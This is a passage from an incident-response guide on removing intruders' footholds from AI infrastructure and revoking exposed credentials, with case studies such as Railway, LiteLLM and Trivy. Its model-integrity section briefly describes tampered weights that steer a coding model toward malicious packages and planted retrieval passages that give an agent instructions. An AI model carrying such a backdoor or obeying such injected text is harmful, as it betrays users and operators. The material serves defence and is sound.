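A foothold can also survive an official update. In April 2025, CISA's *Fortinet Releases Advisory on New Post-Exploitation Technique for Known Vulnerabilities* (2025) warned about FortiGate firewalls that attackers had broken into through three older flaws. The attackers had left a symbolic link, a small file that points to another place on the disk. According to NCSC Ireland (2025), they put the link in the folder of language files for the firewall's remote-access service, SSL-VPN, and it led to the device's root file system.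 The link let them keep reading the device's files, possibly including its configuration, after the owner had fixed the original flaws. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2025) dates the exploitation back to 2023 and says the readable files may have included credentials and keys.

CISA told owners to install versions that remove the link, including 7.2.11, 7.0.17 and 6.4.16, review the configuration of every affected device and reset any credentials that might have leaked. Ten months later, Fortinet's *SSL-VPN Symlink Persistence Patch Bypass* (2026) disclosed that specially made requests could bypass the fix on devices that attackers had already compromised. It listed every 7.2, 7.0 and 6.4 version as affected, including those three. CISA added the bypass to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 27 July 2026, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Fortinet security advisory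 (AV26-109)* (2026).

An owner on one of those older lines who followed the 2025 advice could therefore have been running an affected version more than a year later. An update meant to remove a foothold is worth installing, but the owner still needs to check that the foothold is gone.

### Altered models, images and retrieval data

Microsoft reports no altered models in its three cases. An intruder who can write to a company's model storage could still leave a foothold there, and it would survive even if the company replaced every server that loads the models.

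Some model files can run code when a program opens them. Older files for PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, use a Python format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding objects. Those instructions can call Python functions, including ones that start programs. Recent versions of PyTorch block most such calls by default, but a developer can switch the protection off. The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only numbers and a description of how to arrange them.

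A model folder can be unsafe even if the weights are in a safe format. Some models come with their own Python code, which the loading software runs if the operator has allowed it. The folder may also contain adapters, small files that adjust a model's behaviour without changing the main weights. An adapter is easier for an intruder to replace than a large model file, and a company that trained its own adapters can't compare them with a public copy.

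An altered file can do harm without containing any code. For example, changed weights might make a coding model recommend a malicious package, and a malware scan would not flag them. Comparing hashes detects changes to a file whether or not they involve code. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, any change to the file produces a different hash.

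The comparison takes four steps:

1. Attach the model store, read-only, to a clean machine. An intruder may have altered the tools on the old one.
2. Calculate the hash of every file in the model's folder, including code, settings and adapters.
3. Compare the results with a reference the intruder could not have changed, such as the publisher's hashes for that exact version or a write-protected backup.
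4. Investigate any file that differs, is missing or has no counterpart in the reference.

A list of hashes kept in the same folder as the model is no use as a reference, because anyone who could replace the model could replace the list. The reference also has to predate the intrusion, so the invented company needs a copy from before day −7, where its log search begins. The check is quick, since reading the 140 GB model file at 500 MB a second takes less than five minutes.

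A mismatch can have a harmless cause, since converting a model to another format also changes its hash. The team should either replace the file or, if the conversion is repeatable, redo it from a trusted original and compare the results. A match shows only that the file is the same as the reference, which may itself be malicious. The poisoned March or October release of LiteLLM, for example, would have matched the official package because the official package was the malicious one.

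Container images need a similar check. The registry that stores images gives each one a digest, which is a hash of its contents, and usually a tag, which is a name such as `latest`. Someone with the right permissions can move a tag to a different image, so the tag doesn't identify what is running. Responders should compare the digest of each running image with the one the build pipeline recorded. If the intruder could also reach the pipeline, that record is unreliable and the company has to rebuild the image from trusted source code.

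Retrieval databases change whenever someone adds a document, so they can't be checked against a single correct hash. It is better to keep the original documents in protected storage, check those, and rebuild the database from them. Any passage in the old database that has no source document is then worth examining, because an intruder may have inserted it to give the model instructions. This matters most when the model is part of an agent that can act on what it reads.

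### Clean or rebuild

Cleaning means finding each foothold and deleting it. Rebuilding means replacing the machine, which also removes footholds that nobody found. This is a large advantage when there are several. Suppose an intruder left five footholds and the team has a 90% chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the team finds all five only 59% of the time:

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

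In the other 41% of cases, at least one remains. In real searches, finding one foothold is rarely independent of finding another, since one missing log can hide several. Still, a search can be good at finding individual footholds and often leave one behind.

To remove a foothold, the team also has to understand how it works. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, analysed a backdoor called Firestarter that attackers had put on Firepower firewalls. When an administrator restarted the device normally, the backdoor saved a copy of itself in a file that looked like a log and added itself to the startup list. After the restart it ran again, restored the original list and deleted the copy. Restarting the firewall normally to clear its memory would therefore have left the backdoor running, with nothing unusual in the startup list. Cutting the power removed the backdoor because it couldn't save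 a copy first.

CISA says Firestarter can also survive firmware patching. CISA found the backdoor on a federal agency's device after noticing suspicious connections in network monitoring, according to CyberScoop. SecurityWeek reports that CISA then gave agencies until 24 April 2026 for checks and updates and until 30 April for the hard reset, along with instructions for making core dumps, which are copies of a device's memory. A responder should make this copy before cutting the power.

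There are good reasons to clean a server instead of rebuilding it. A rebuild can take days if the company never documented the server's setup, and the service may be essential. A hurried rebuild also destroys evidence and can bring the same problem back. If the team copies over the old home folders, the intruder's login key may come with them, and if the team connects the new server to the internet before patching it, attackers may be back within hours.

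The decision depends mainly on what the intruder could do and whether a trusted source exists:

- If the flaw only let someone read data, there is probably no foothold to remove. Patching and revoking credentials may be enough.
- If the intruder could run commands inside a container, replace the container from a trusted image and check its attached storage.
- If they had administrator rights or control of Docker, rebuild the host.
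- If no trusted source predates the intrusion, cleaning may be the only way to restore service quickly. Limit the machine's access and watch its traffic until there is a replacement.

Rebuilding should be the default for gateways, retrieval platforms and workflow engines, since companies usually run them from images they can redeploy. Databases are harder because they hold information that exists nowhere else. A company can rebuild the database server, but someone has to review the users, workflows and settings stored in the database before reconnecting it.

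### Evict now or watch

Removing one foothold can alert the intruder to the investigation. They may then switch to another foothold, delete logs or quickly copy whatever they came for. Once a team has found every foothold, it can remove them all at once, which is the best reason to delay removal.

In 2014, staff at the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which holds records on federal employees, watched an intruder move through their network until they saw keystroke-recording software on several database administrators' computers. The intruder was also getting close to background files for security clearances. On 27 May, OPM carried out a planned eviction it called the "Big Bang", as Krebs on Security (2016) recounts from a congressional report. CBS News quotes an OPM official as saying that by then the risk of evicting the intruder too early "had come and gone".

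The eviction missed a second intruder. SecurityWeek reports that this one had entered on 7 May 2014 with credentials stolen from a contractor and went undetected for nearly a year. The intruder took background investigation files in July and August, personnel records in December and fingerprint data in early 2015. OPM discovered the breach in April 2015.

Jason Chaffetz, who chaired the House committee that investigated, argued that OPM should have secured its data in March 2014 and then "pulled the plug", according to Dark Reading. That would have been before the second intruder entered on 7 May. It might not have kept the second intruder out, since their credentials came from a contractor, but the committee's report suggests they may have used manuals that the first intruder had taken. Waiting also gave OPM less than it expected, because watching the first intruder taught its staff nothing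 about the second, whom they hadn't detected.

AI systems often give defenders even less time. An intruder with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy the invented company's 140 GB model in about 19 minutes. Someone with a stolen provider key can run up charges from anywhere, bypassing the gateway the team is watching. The agent that broke into Hugging Face took about 160 actions an hour, faster than most teams could follow live.

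Watching therefore makes sense only if all of these hold:

- There is evidence of footholds the team hasn't yet located.
- Monitoring covers the network as well as the affected machines.
- The team can cut off the intruder within minutes, at any hour.
- The intruder can't reach model weights, signing keys or customer data, or the team can block that access without giving itself away.

The team should also agree beforehand on a deadline for eviction and on what will trigger it immediately, such as a large outbound transfer or a login to the secret store. Without a deadline, the team can easily keep postponing eviction to look for further evidence.

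Most intrusions like the ones at Microsoft's customers won't meet these conditions. If a gateway holding provider keys is running a miner, the owner should save its memory, disconnect it from the network and start revoking the keys the same day. Disconnecting the gateway usually preserves its disk for the search, and the team can look for related footholds elsewhere while the intruder is locked out of that machine.

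## Listing the credentials an intruder could reach

The owner of a compromised gateway can revoke only the keys they know about. One of those keys may open a second system that holds more keys, and further copies may sit in logs or old backups. In May 2026 Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, changed the credentials that a malicious software package had put at risk but missed one, according to its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*. An attacker used that credential to copy all of the company's code repositories and then demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay. According to The Stack's *How GitHub and Grafana were hit by supply chain attacks* (2026), staff had judged one automated workflow unaffected, but a later review found that it had been compromised.

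### Following each credential to the next

The list should contain everything the intruder could have read, whether or not a log shows them reading it. A team can build it in four steps:

1. Write down every credential the compromised process could read.
2. For each one, write down the systems it opens.
3. Add every credential that someone inside those systems could read.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round adds nothing new.

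Mathematicians call this reachability in a graph. The points of the graph are systems and credentials. An arrow runs from each system to the credentials readable there, and from each credential to the systems it opens. If $$R_n$$ is the set of points reached after *n* rounds, the next round gives:

$$R_{n+1} = R_n \cup \{v : \text{some } u \in R_n \text{ has an arrow to } v\}$$

The list is complete when a round adds nothing to it, which must happen eventually because a company has a finite number of systems and credentials. Some entries depend on two others. To read an encrypted password, for example, an intruder needs both the encrypted text and the key, so the password joins the list once both are on it.

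It is easy to list too few credentials in this first step. A gateway process can usually read its own environment and memory, every file its Linux account may open, and every row its database password gives access to. On a cloud machine, it can often also request temporary credentials for the machine's role. If the intruder had administrator rights, or control of Docker as in Microsoft's Kestra case, the list starts with everything on the host, including other programs' secrets.

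### The method on the invented gateway

The invented company's gateway holds 314 secrets, and the gateway's cloud role can read the company's secret store. Suppose the store contains 20 more: tokens for the agent's 4 OAuth grants, a token for the build server, and 15 passwords for internal programs. One of the grants lets the agent read a mailbox.

| Round | What the intruder can now get into | New credentials | Total |
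|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gateway and its database | 314 | 314 |
| 2 | The secret store, through the gateway's cloud role | 20 | 334 |
| 3 | The build server, through its token, and the mailbox, through the agent's grant | 6 on the server, 1 in an old email | 341 |
| 4 | An old test server, through a deployment key from the build server | 1, plus 2 already listed | 342 |
| 5 | Nothing new | 0 | 342 |

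Only 28 of the 342 credentials are outside the gateway, but they include the build server's key for signing the company's container images. If the team overlooks the build server's token, it also misses the 7 credentials reachable through it. The model file is also reachable in round 2, but it isn't a credential, so it belongs on a separate list of data the intruder may have copied.

For each credential, the team should also record who owns it and every program that uses it. Menow's *Railway : vos clés AWS et Google Cloud nécessitent aussi des vérifications* points out that the same cloud key may be in use on a developer's laptop or in a build pipeline. Replacing it in only one place may break a forgotten program.

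### How a build credential led to customers' keys at Railway

Railway hosts applications for other developers, who store their API keys and passwords with it as environment variables. In October 2026 an intruder moved through Railway's systems much as described above. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the company's post-mortem, dates the first exploit to 07:28 UTC on 20 October. Railway's engineers noticed the intruder at 13:58, six and a half hours later, and the incident lasted until 09:24 the next morning.

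iTnews sets out the chain from the post-mortem. The intruder used a previously unknown flaw in Railway's build infrastructure to read files on a host machine, and found a credential there that the build servers used. Railway meant it only for tasks such as uploading finished container images. According to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000 in fraudulent*, the intruder tried it on various systems without success before finding that it worked on Temporal, Railway's internal workflow system. Temporal accepted it as a trusted client, which exposed the stored histories of 353 builds and a copy of Railway's source code.

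In the source code, the intruder found a misconfigured identity binding, a rule that decides which system may act under which cloud identity. This gave them temporary cloud credentials, which they used to reach a machine holding a credential that could decrypt customers' variables. TechRadar adds that they also gained access to the production database where Railway kept the encrypted variables, so they had both the encrypted data and the means to decrypt it.

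The intruder decrypted variables for at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000, though Railway has not confirmed that many thefts. The intruder also took tokens for accounts that 1,852 users had linked to Railway, such as GitHub accounts. Inc. Russia reports that these included keys for AI agents, and that Railway found no evidence of anyone downloading customers' code repositories or entering their databases. The intruder searched for variables named like AI provider keys, according to database logs, and Railway estimates the unauthorised AI usage at $740,000. It has promised to cover losses that the providers don't refund. Railway says the intruder used AI models with their safety restrictions removed, but it has not published its evidence.

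A list based on Railway's intentions would have shown the build credential opening only the image store. It also opened Temporal, solely because of how someone had configured Temporal. Teams should therefore try each exposed credential against every internal system from a clean machine to see what it opens. They should also treat stolen source code as a route to further access, because an intruder can search it for keys and for mistakes in trust rules.

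In August 2026 an intruder followed a similar chain at Zeabur, the deployment platform where a replacement key was stolen from a backup. Zeabur's *August 2026 security incident* (2026) reports that the intruder used a flaw in a public service to reach the internal network, and found an old but powerful API key in a cache there. That key gave access to the settings of an internal management service, which included the root key of Zeabur's Amazon cloud account. A root key normally gives full control of the account.

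The same intruder created new keys for Zeabur's AI service. Zeabur revoked them and found no sign that anyone had used them. A search of old settings would have missed these keys because they didn't exist before the break-in. The list should therefore include every credential created since the intruder got in or, if nobody knows when that was, since the start of the period covered by the log search.

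### Copies in logs, tickets and old systems

Credentials often end up in places that weren't meant to hold them. On 18 March 2026 LiteLLM reported a logging fault in its gateway, unrelated to that month's poisoned release. Operators can add a "guardrail" to the gateway to check each request, for instance to block personal data. If a custom guardrail returned the whole request, the gateway could log all of it, including the Authorization header, which carries the sender's API key.

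The keys could then appear in plain text in the gateway's spending logs, which administrators could see, and in traces, which record a request's path through a system. Anyone with access to the monitoring platform could read the traces, so an account that was only supposed to view performance charts might have given an intruder working keys. LiteLLM lists the duration of the fault as "Unknown", so an operator who used such a guardrail should search every log and trace they still have. Installing the fix doesn't remove keys that were already recorded, and any key the search finds belongs on the list if the intruder could read the log or trace containing it.

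Support tickets can also contain credentials. In August 2025, attackers used OAuth credentials stolen from a chatbot supplier to copy the text of support cases from Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up other companies' websites. Cloudflare (2025) searched the stolen text for secrets and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced all of them, although it had seen no suspicious use, and urged customers to change any credentials they had sent to its support staff.

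Searching a copy of the stolen data is a good way to find exposed credentials. Scanning tools can do much of this by looking for the known formats of API keys, but they are less reliable at finding a password that someone typed in the middle of a sentence. An AI company should also search its stored prompts and its retrieval database, since users paste keys into chats when they ask for help with code.

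The table lists other places where copies often remain.

| Place | How a credential gets there | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | They copy settings and databases as they were that day | Every backup the intruder could read, including recent ones |
| Container image layers | A file deleted in a later build step remains in an earlier layer | Each layer, and the recorded build commands |
| Build caches | The build server keeps files to speed up the next build | Caches shared between projects |
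| Notebooks | The file can store each command's output, so a printed key stays in it | Saved outputs and older versions |
| Code history | Deleting a file leaves it in earlier versions | All branches and copies |
| Systems being retired | Their keys can outlive them | Test servers, trial projects and closed accounts |

Deleting a leaked copy of a credential doesn't make the credential safe, because someone may already have copied it. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Multiple secrets leaked to public* (2025) records that, after secrets leaked through a file in a code repository, staff had GitHub remove the file and its history. They also took the more important step of revoking the GitHub token and testing that it no longer worked. Their follow-up tasks included finding out where the token had been in use and what had stopped working.

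The same applies to systems that a company is about to shut down. After its own incident in April 2026, the web-hosting company Vercel (2026) told customers to rotate a project or account's secrets before deleting it, because those secrets could still open production systems afterward. Once a project is deleted, it can be hard to find out which secrets it held.

### The key LiteLLM flagged but did not revoke

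Listing an exposed credential does not protect a system until someone revokes it, as LiteLLM's developers learned in October 2026. According to the project's root-cause analysis, as recounted in The Vanguard USA (2026), on 27 May someone put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to a deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental product separate from the gateway. The team noticed the mistake and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

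An attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days later. The Agent Platform held a GitHub token so that it could propose changes to LiteLLM's code. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation, and nobody had limited what it could do. The attacker extracted the token and gained owner-level access to every repository.

The attacker then added code that made LiteLLM's build system send out its secrets, and so obtained tokens for two engineers who could manage releases. LiteLLM had required approval for each release from an account locked to a particular device. Shortly before the attack, it relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the poisoned release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

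Version 1.107.0 went up on the Python Package Index, the main public store of Python software, at 11:39 UTC on 21 October. The index quarantined it at 13:20, after 101 minutes and about 49,000 downloads. Some of those downloads may have been automated systems fetching the same package many times, but The Record, a security news site, put the number of affected users in the tens of thousands. The attacker had also altered the project's container images.

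The open key let the attacker get around LiteLLM's other safeguards. After the poisoned release in March, LiteLLM's *Security townhall updates* announced plans for isolated build environments, short-lived credentials and checks on releases. None of this stopped the October release, which LiteLLM says its own pipeline "built, signed and published". Requiring two engineers only helps if an attacker has to compromise them separately, and here one break-in produced both tokens.

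Leaving the key unrevoked was one of several mistakes. The attack might also have failed if the Agent Platform had held a token limited to proposing changes, or if LiteLLM had kept the stricter approval rule. But revoking the key would probably have been the easiest fix, and the team already knew it had to be done. The security firm SOCRadar traces the March release to a similar lapse, in which someone rotated a credential without fully revoking the old one.

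Companies that installed version 1.107.0 need to look beyond the gateway when making their own lists of credentials. The malware ran whenever anyone started Python in the affected environment, even if LiteLLM never ran. It also searched the gateway's database for stored provider credentials. The first round should therefore include every credential that a Python program in that environment could read, as well as those in the database.

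### Which credentials come first

A team with 342 credentials to revoke has to start somewhere. Three properties determine how urgent each one is:

- **Privilege** is what a thief could do with the credential, including everything it leads to.
- **Remaining lifetime** is how long it will keep working if nobody acts.
- **Ease of use** depends on where it works from and what else the thief needs.

A credential's label can be misleading about its privilege. LiteLLM's master key belonged to an experimental platform and might have looked unimportant. The team could have measured its privilege by running the reachability method again from that key. The search would have led to the owner's token and from there to every repository.

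For the invented company, the ranking might look like this:

| Credential | Privilege | Remaining lifetime | Ease of use | Revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build server token | Leads to the signing key and deployment keys | Until revoked | Works from anywhere | First hour |
| 12 provider keys | Paid use of outside models | Until revoked | Work from anywhere | First hour |
| Temporary credential for the gateway's role | Reads the secret store and model file | A few hours | Works from anywhere | First hour |
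| Agent's 4 grants | Mail and other connected services | Until revoked | May also need the agent's own secret | First day |
| Database password | All of the gateway's records | Until changed | Works only inside the network | First day |
| Master key and 300 user keys | Control and use of the gateway | Until revoked | Useless while the gateway is offline | Before it reconnects |

Cloud and provider keys rank high because thieves use them quickly. After the October LiteLLM release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials for access to AI models within about four and a half hours. At Railway, the intruder picked out AI keys by their names, so a clearly labelled provider key is probably among the first a thief will try. The 301 keys in the last row rank last only if the gateway stays offline, and they move up if the company needs it back sooner.

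A short lifetime lowers a credential's rank only if the intruder can't renew it. Menow reports Railway's warning that temporary tokens obtained with a Google Cloud key can keep working for up to an hour after a customer disables the key. The key matters more than the tokens because the intruder can use it to obtain new ones until someone disables it.

Testing which credentials still work can shorten the list. In November 2025, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud 2.0 stole about 400,000 apparent secrets from software developers and published them. A scanning tool could confirm only about 10,000 as valid, according to IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* (2025). But on 1 December, more than 60% of the stolen tokens for npm, a public store of JavaScript software, still worked. A scanner can't test some credentials, such as a password for a database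 it can't reach. A failed test is therefore a weak reason to drop a credential, and it is safer to wait until the service that issued it confirms it has expired or been revoked.

### Everything, or only what was reachable

Rotating every credential in the company protects against mistakes in the list. Grafana's staff thought their list was complete, and Railway's engineers presumably didn't know that Temporal would accept a build credential. After the October release, LiteLLM said it was revoking every token for all its internal systems and suppliers. This was reasonable because the attacker had had owner-level access to LiteLLM's code for up to 11 days.

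The disadvantage is the cost. Suppose the invented company has 1,000 credentials in total, so 658 are not on the list. Replacing those at $100 each would cost $65,800. If there is a 5% chance that the intruder reached one of them by a route the team missed, and the resulting loss would be $200,000, the expected loss is $10,000. Rotating everything would be worth the money only if that chance were above about 33%:

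$$\frac{65{,}800}{200{,}000} \approx 0.33$$

The company could instead extend the list to the most powerful credentials just outside it. If 40 of the 658 account for 80% of the expected loss, replacing them costs $4,000 and removes $8,000 of that loss. The 5% is a guess, and the team should raise it if testing has found arrows that nobody expected.

Railway had to make this choice for its customers. Cooper (2026), in *Security Disclosure*, told all users on 21 October to replace every variable they had stored, although early analysis suggested that only some were affected. Based on Railway's later upper limit on the number of affected workspaces, at least 53 unaffected workspaces received this advice for each one that may have been affected. The advice was still sound, because Railway couldn't yet tell which customers were affected and the thieves were after keys they could use immediately.

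The advice was hard to follow, though, because Railway had paused all deployments while it investigated. Applications on Railway read their variables only when they start, as Railway's *Rotate credentials zero downtime* explains, so a new key has no effect until the customer redeploys the application. Customers could revoke a stolen key at once and lose the service that depended on it, or leave the key working until deployments resumed. For a provider key with no spending limit, revoking it at once was probably the better choice, despite the outage.

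Railway also widened its list that day. It ended users' OAuth sessions because of "impact from adjacent cache systems" (Railway, *Dashboard and API unavailable, builds paused*, 2026), so those users had to log in again. Ending sessions takes little effort compared with replacing keys, so a team can do it for everyone even when it limits the rest of the rotation.

Rotating everything is the better choice in three situations:

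- The intruder reached a system that can issue or decrypt credentials for the whole company.
- Nobody can establish what the compromised accounts could read.
- The company has so few credentials that replacing them all is quicker than tracing the routes between them.

A team that plans to replace every credential still needs an inventory, because it can overlook a key in an old notebook or a forgotten test project. The systems missing from the company's records are also likely to be the ones nobody is watching. The team should start with the credentials it knows the intruder could reach, since replacing 1,000 credentials in alphabetical order could leave a provider key working for days.

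## Revoking and replacing credentials

Issuing a new key doesn't usually cancel the old one. Many services let a customer hold several keys at once, so a team can install a new key on every server and leave the stolen one working. Some companies don't replace the key at all. Chatwoot, which makes customer-support software, patched a flaw in its blog's publishing software but didn't change the credentials that the flaw may have exposed. Chatwoot's *Incident Report* (Narayanan, 2026) describes a compromise from May to September 2026 in which an attacker used an API key to put spam links into published posts. The harm was small because the server held only the blog, which is much less than an AI gateway holds.

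### The procedure

Once the team has its list of credentials the intruder could reach, it should work in this order:

1. Close every route by which the intruder could read a new secret, including footholds, cloud roles, the secret store, the build server and backups.
2. Revoke the stolen credentials at the services that issued them.
3. End open sessions, and revoke refresh tokens and OAuth grants.
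4. Replace every signing key the intruder could have read, and make all services stop trusting the old one.
5. Create the replacements on a clean machine and install them only on clean machines.
6. Try each old credential and confirm that the service rejects it.

The team can revoke credentials before step 1 is finished, because cancelling a key gives the intruder nothing, but it has to wait until then to issue replacements. If the intruder has a signing key, steps 3 and 4 should be done together, because the intruder can sign new login tokens and open a new session as soon as the team ends the old one.

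Revoking a cloud role's credentials is harder than revoking a password. A machine with a role requests temporary credentials from the cloud service, and removing the role from the machine doesn't cancel the credentials it has already received. On Amazon's cloud, an administrator can add a rule to the role that rejects all credentials issued before a chosen time. Legitimate programs then request new ones. An intruder who is still on the machine can do the same, so the team has to disconnect the machine before adding the rule.

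In step 5, "clean" also applies to the laptop an administrator uses to create the keys. In October 2026 the hosting company ITLDC warned customers that an attacker may have read the disk images of their virtual servers, which can contain private login keys. ITLDC's *Security Notice* (2026) tells them to generate a new key pair on a trusted system, install the new public key wherever they need access, check that it works and only then remove the old one. This order avoids locking the owner out, but both keys work for a short time.

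### Twelve new keys and one stolen role

The invented company's gateway holds 12 provider keys. Creating, installing and testing a replacement takes 20 minutes, so one person needs four hours for all of them:

$$12 \times 20 \text{ minutes} = 240 \text{ minutes} = 4 \text{ hours}$$

The staff save each new key in the company's secret store, but the intruder still has a working credential for the gateway's cloud role, which can read the store. If the intruder checks the store once an hour, they find three new keys each time and have all 12 when the staff finish. The staff's four hours of work leave the intruder with the same access they had that morning.

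Suppose blocking the role takes 15 minutes. The total time depends on when the staff block it, because they have to replace any new keys they saved before the block.

| When the staff block the role | New keys exposed | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first key | 0 | 4 h 15 min |
| After 6 keys | 6 | 6 h 15 min |
| After all 12 keys | 12 | 8 h 15 min |

The last row assumes that the staff discover the mistake. If they don't, they will record the rotation as complete while the intruder uses the new keys.

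Installing and testing take up most of the 20 minutes. If revoking a key takes two minutes, the staff can revoke all 12 old keys in 24 minutes and then deal with the role before creating any replacements. The gateway can't reach any models until the replacements are in place, and the staff have to decide separately whether that outage is acceptable.

### What revocation does to each type of credential

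When a program sends an API key, the service normally looks it up in its records. Deleting the record makes the next request fail, although some servers cache recent look-ups and may accept the key for a few more minutes. Many services can also disable a key reversibly. If nobody is sure which programs depend on a key, staff can disable it, see which programs stop working and install a new key in those.

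A session cookie often contains only a random number, which the server looks up in a list of open sessions. Deleting that entry logs out everyone who has the cookie, which a password change alone may not do. The web host DreamHost did both after attackers took session data from some webmail users in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *DreamHost admits major cyberattack saw hackers steal customer data and access inboxes* (2026).

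The login service that issued a stolen refresh token can cancel it, which stops the thief from using it to get new access tokens. Access tokens the thief already has may still work until they expire.

This delay comes from self-contained signed tokens, of which the JSON Web Token is the most common. Such a token states who the user is, what they may do and when the token expires, and it carries the issuer's signature. The receiving service checks the signature itself without contacting the issuer, so there is no record to delete. If a token's lifetime is *L* and the thief obtained the last one at time *t*, access ends at:

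$$t_{\text{end}} = t + L$$

If access tokens last one hour, a thief who renews one at 11:59 can use it until 12:59, even if the team revokes the refresh token at noon. The team can wait for the access token to expire, make every service check a list of revoked tokens, or replace the signing key, which invalidates everyone's tokens at once and forces all users to log in again.

A thief who has the signing key can create tokens with any user's name and any expiry date, so waiting for tokens to expire doesn't help. Every service has to stop accepting that key. In a routine replacement, administrators usually let services trust both the old and new keys for a while so that existing tokens still work. After a theft, they should skip this period and refresh any copies of the trusted-key list that services have stored.

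| Credential | How to cancel it | What may still work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Delete or disable it at the issuer | The same key for a few minutes, and any keys the thief created |
| SSH login key | Remove the public half from every machine | Logins already open, and machines the team missed |
| Session cookie | Delete the session on the server | Other sessions of the same user |
| Refresh token | Revoke it, or the whole grant, at the login service | Access tokens already issued, until they expire |
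| Self-contained signed token | Let it expire, block it by list, or replace the signing key | The token, at any service that doesn't check the list |
| Signing key | Remove it from every service's trusted keys | Forged tokens, at any service that still trusts the key |

### SharePoint keys and Citrix sessions

Microsoft's guidance on the SharePoint attacks of July 2025 addressed stolen signing keys. A SharePoint server sends some page data to the browser and gets it back with the next request. It signs the data with a "machine key" so that it can check that the returned data is its own. An attacker with this key can sign malicious data, which the server accepts and unpacks, running the attacker's code. The patch fixed the flaw that attackers had used to steal the keys, but those who already had a key could still forge requests with valid signatures.

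Microsoft therefore told customers to replace the machine keys after installing the update and to restart the web server on every SharePoint machine. CISA advised replacing the keys both before and after the update. The first replacement shuts out anyone who has already stolen the key. The second is necessary because the new key was on a vulnerable server until the update was installed, so someone could have stolen it too.

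A 2023 flaw in Citrix NetScaler, known as Citrix Bleed, let outsiders read the appliance's memory, which contained the session tokens of logged-in users. An attacker with one of these tokens didn't need the password or the second login check. Citrix released a patch in October 2023, and Mandiant then reported that attackers were using sessions they had stolen before victims patched. Citrix told customers to install the update and end all active and persistent sessions.

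Citrix's bulletin for a similar flaw in June 2025 also specified that customers who ran several appliances together had to upgrade all of them before ending the remote-desktop sessions. Otherwise, users might have logged back in through an appliance that could still leak their new tokens.

A flaw in Metabase, a tool for exploring company databases, made it necessary to both revoke and replace credentials in August 2026. The flaw could give an attacker administrator access and the stored passwords of connected databases. Help Net Security's *Metabase zero-day exploited to access Framework customer data* (2026) reports that the company told customers who ran their own copy to upgrade, revoke active sessions, review API keys and administrator accounts, and rotate credentials. Upgrading Metabase could not change the passwords on the connected databases, so customers had to change them themselves.

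### Trivy, March 2026

Trivy is a free scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known flaws in software. Companies often run it in their build pipelines, where it can read the same secrets as the rest of the build. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) is Aqua Security's account of how an incomplete credential rotation in its open-source project led to a much larger theft.

In late February, attackers used a configuration mistake in Trivy's automated workflows to steal a privileged access token. Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and rotated credentials. It later concluded that the rotation "was not fully comprehensive" and that the attacker still had valid credentials.

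On 19 March at about 17:43 UTC, the attacker used them to alter Trivy's official releases. Many pipelines request Trivy's components by a version tag, which someone with enough permission can move to different code. The attacker moved 76 of the 77 tags on one component and all 7 on another, and published a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. The altered component copied secrets from the build machine and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. Aqua contained the attack about three hours later.

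Aqua contained only part of the attack. On 22 March the attacker published two more malicious Trivy images and made some of Aqua's internal code repositories public. Aqua says this confirms that the attacker had regained access after the containment. According to *Trivy supply chain compromise* (Docker, 2026), people could download malicious images from Docker's public store at various points until 01:36 UTC on 23 March. Aqua found no sign that the attack affected its commercial products, which it builds separately.

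The security vendor ARMO attributes the February theft to an autonomous AI agent called hackerbot-claw, while Aqua refers only to "attackers". The official vulnerability record, reproduced by the security firm Mondoo, describes the first rotation as "not atomic", meaning that Aqua did not revoke all the credentials at the same time. The rotation took a few days, and according to the record, the attacker may have used a still-valid token to read the newly issued secrets. That would be the same mistake as in the example with 12 keys.

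Cardiet (2026), in *The Credentials Were Rotated. They Still Worked*, relays a reconstruction by the security firm CloudSEK in which a token seen in activity around 1 March reappeared in the attack on 19 March. CloudSEK estimates that an automation token stayed usable for roughly 20 days after the rotation, but says it has not verified this forensically. It also found that on 22 March a service account nobody had considered compromised touched 43 repositories in another organisation.

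If CloudSEK is right about the token, Aqua missed a credential, and the attacker didn't need to capture any new ones. Wiz likewise blames unrotated credentials. That seems the better-supported explanation, but the two call for different fixes. A more complete list of credentials would have caught a missed token, but if the intruder could still read new secrets, Aqua would have had to close that access before issuing them.

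### From Trivy to the March LiteLLM release

LiteLLM's build pipeline used Trivy to scan its code. On 24 March, five days after the malicious Trivy release, someone published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the time as 10:39 UTC. Early evidence suggested that the attacker had bypassed the project's normal release process and uploaded both versions to the Python Package Index.

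LiteLLM believes the compromise began with Trivy, though it made that assessment while still investigating. The timing fits, and the malicious Trivy code was built to steal this kind of publishing credential. The company's official container image was unaffected because its build pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

Most of the damage probably came from Trivy itself. Cardiet reports that SOCRadar found records for 2,188 organisations in an archive of the stolen data. Based on the timestamps, collection began before 24 March for 2,085 of them (95%). A company that checked only for the poisoned March release of LiteLLM could therefore have missed the theft. CloudSEK counts more than 2,500 organisations but warns that its figures don't prove that each one lost credentials. Cardiet's employer, Vectra AI, sells security monitoring and appears in the same dataset.

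Victims also can't rely on being notified. Another security firm, Hudson Rock, found many files that contained secrets but had no clear owner. The technical blogger Robert notes that Aqua released its most useful details 13 days after the attack of 19 March. Anyone who ran the affected versions had to start revoking credentials long before they knew exactly what had happened.

### Zeabur's two breaches

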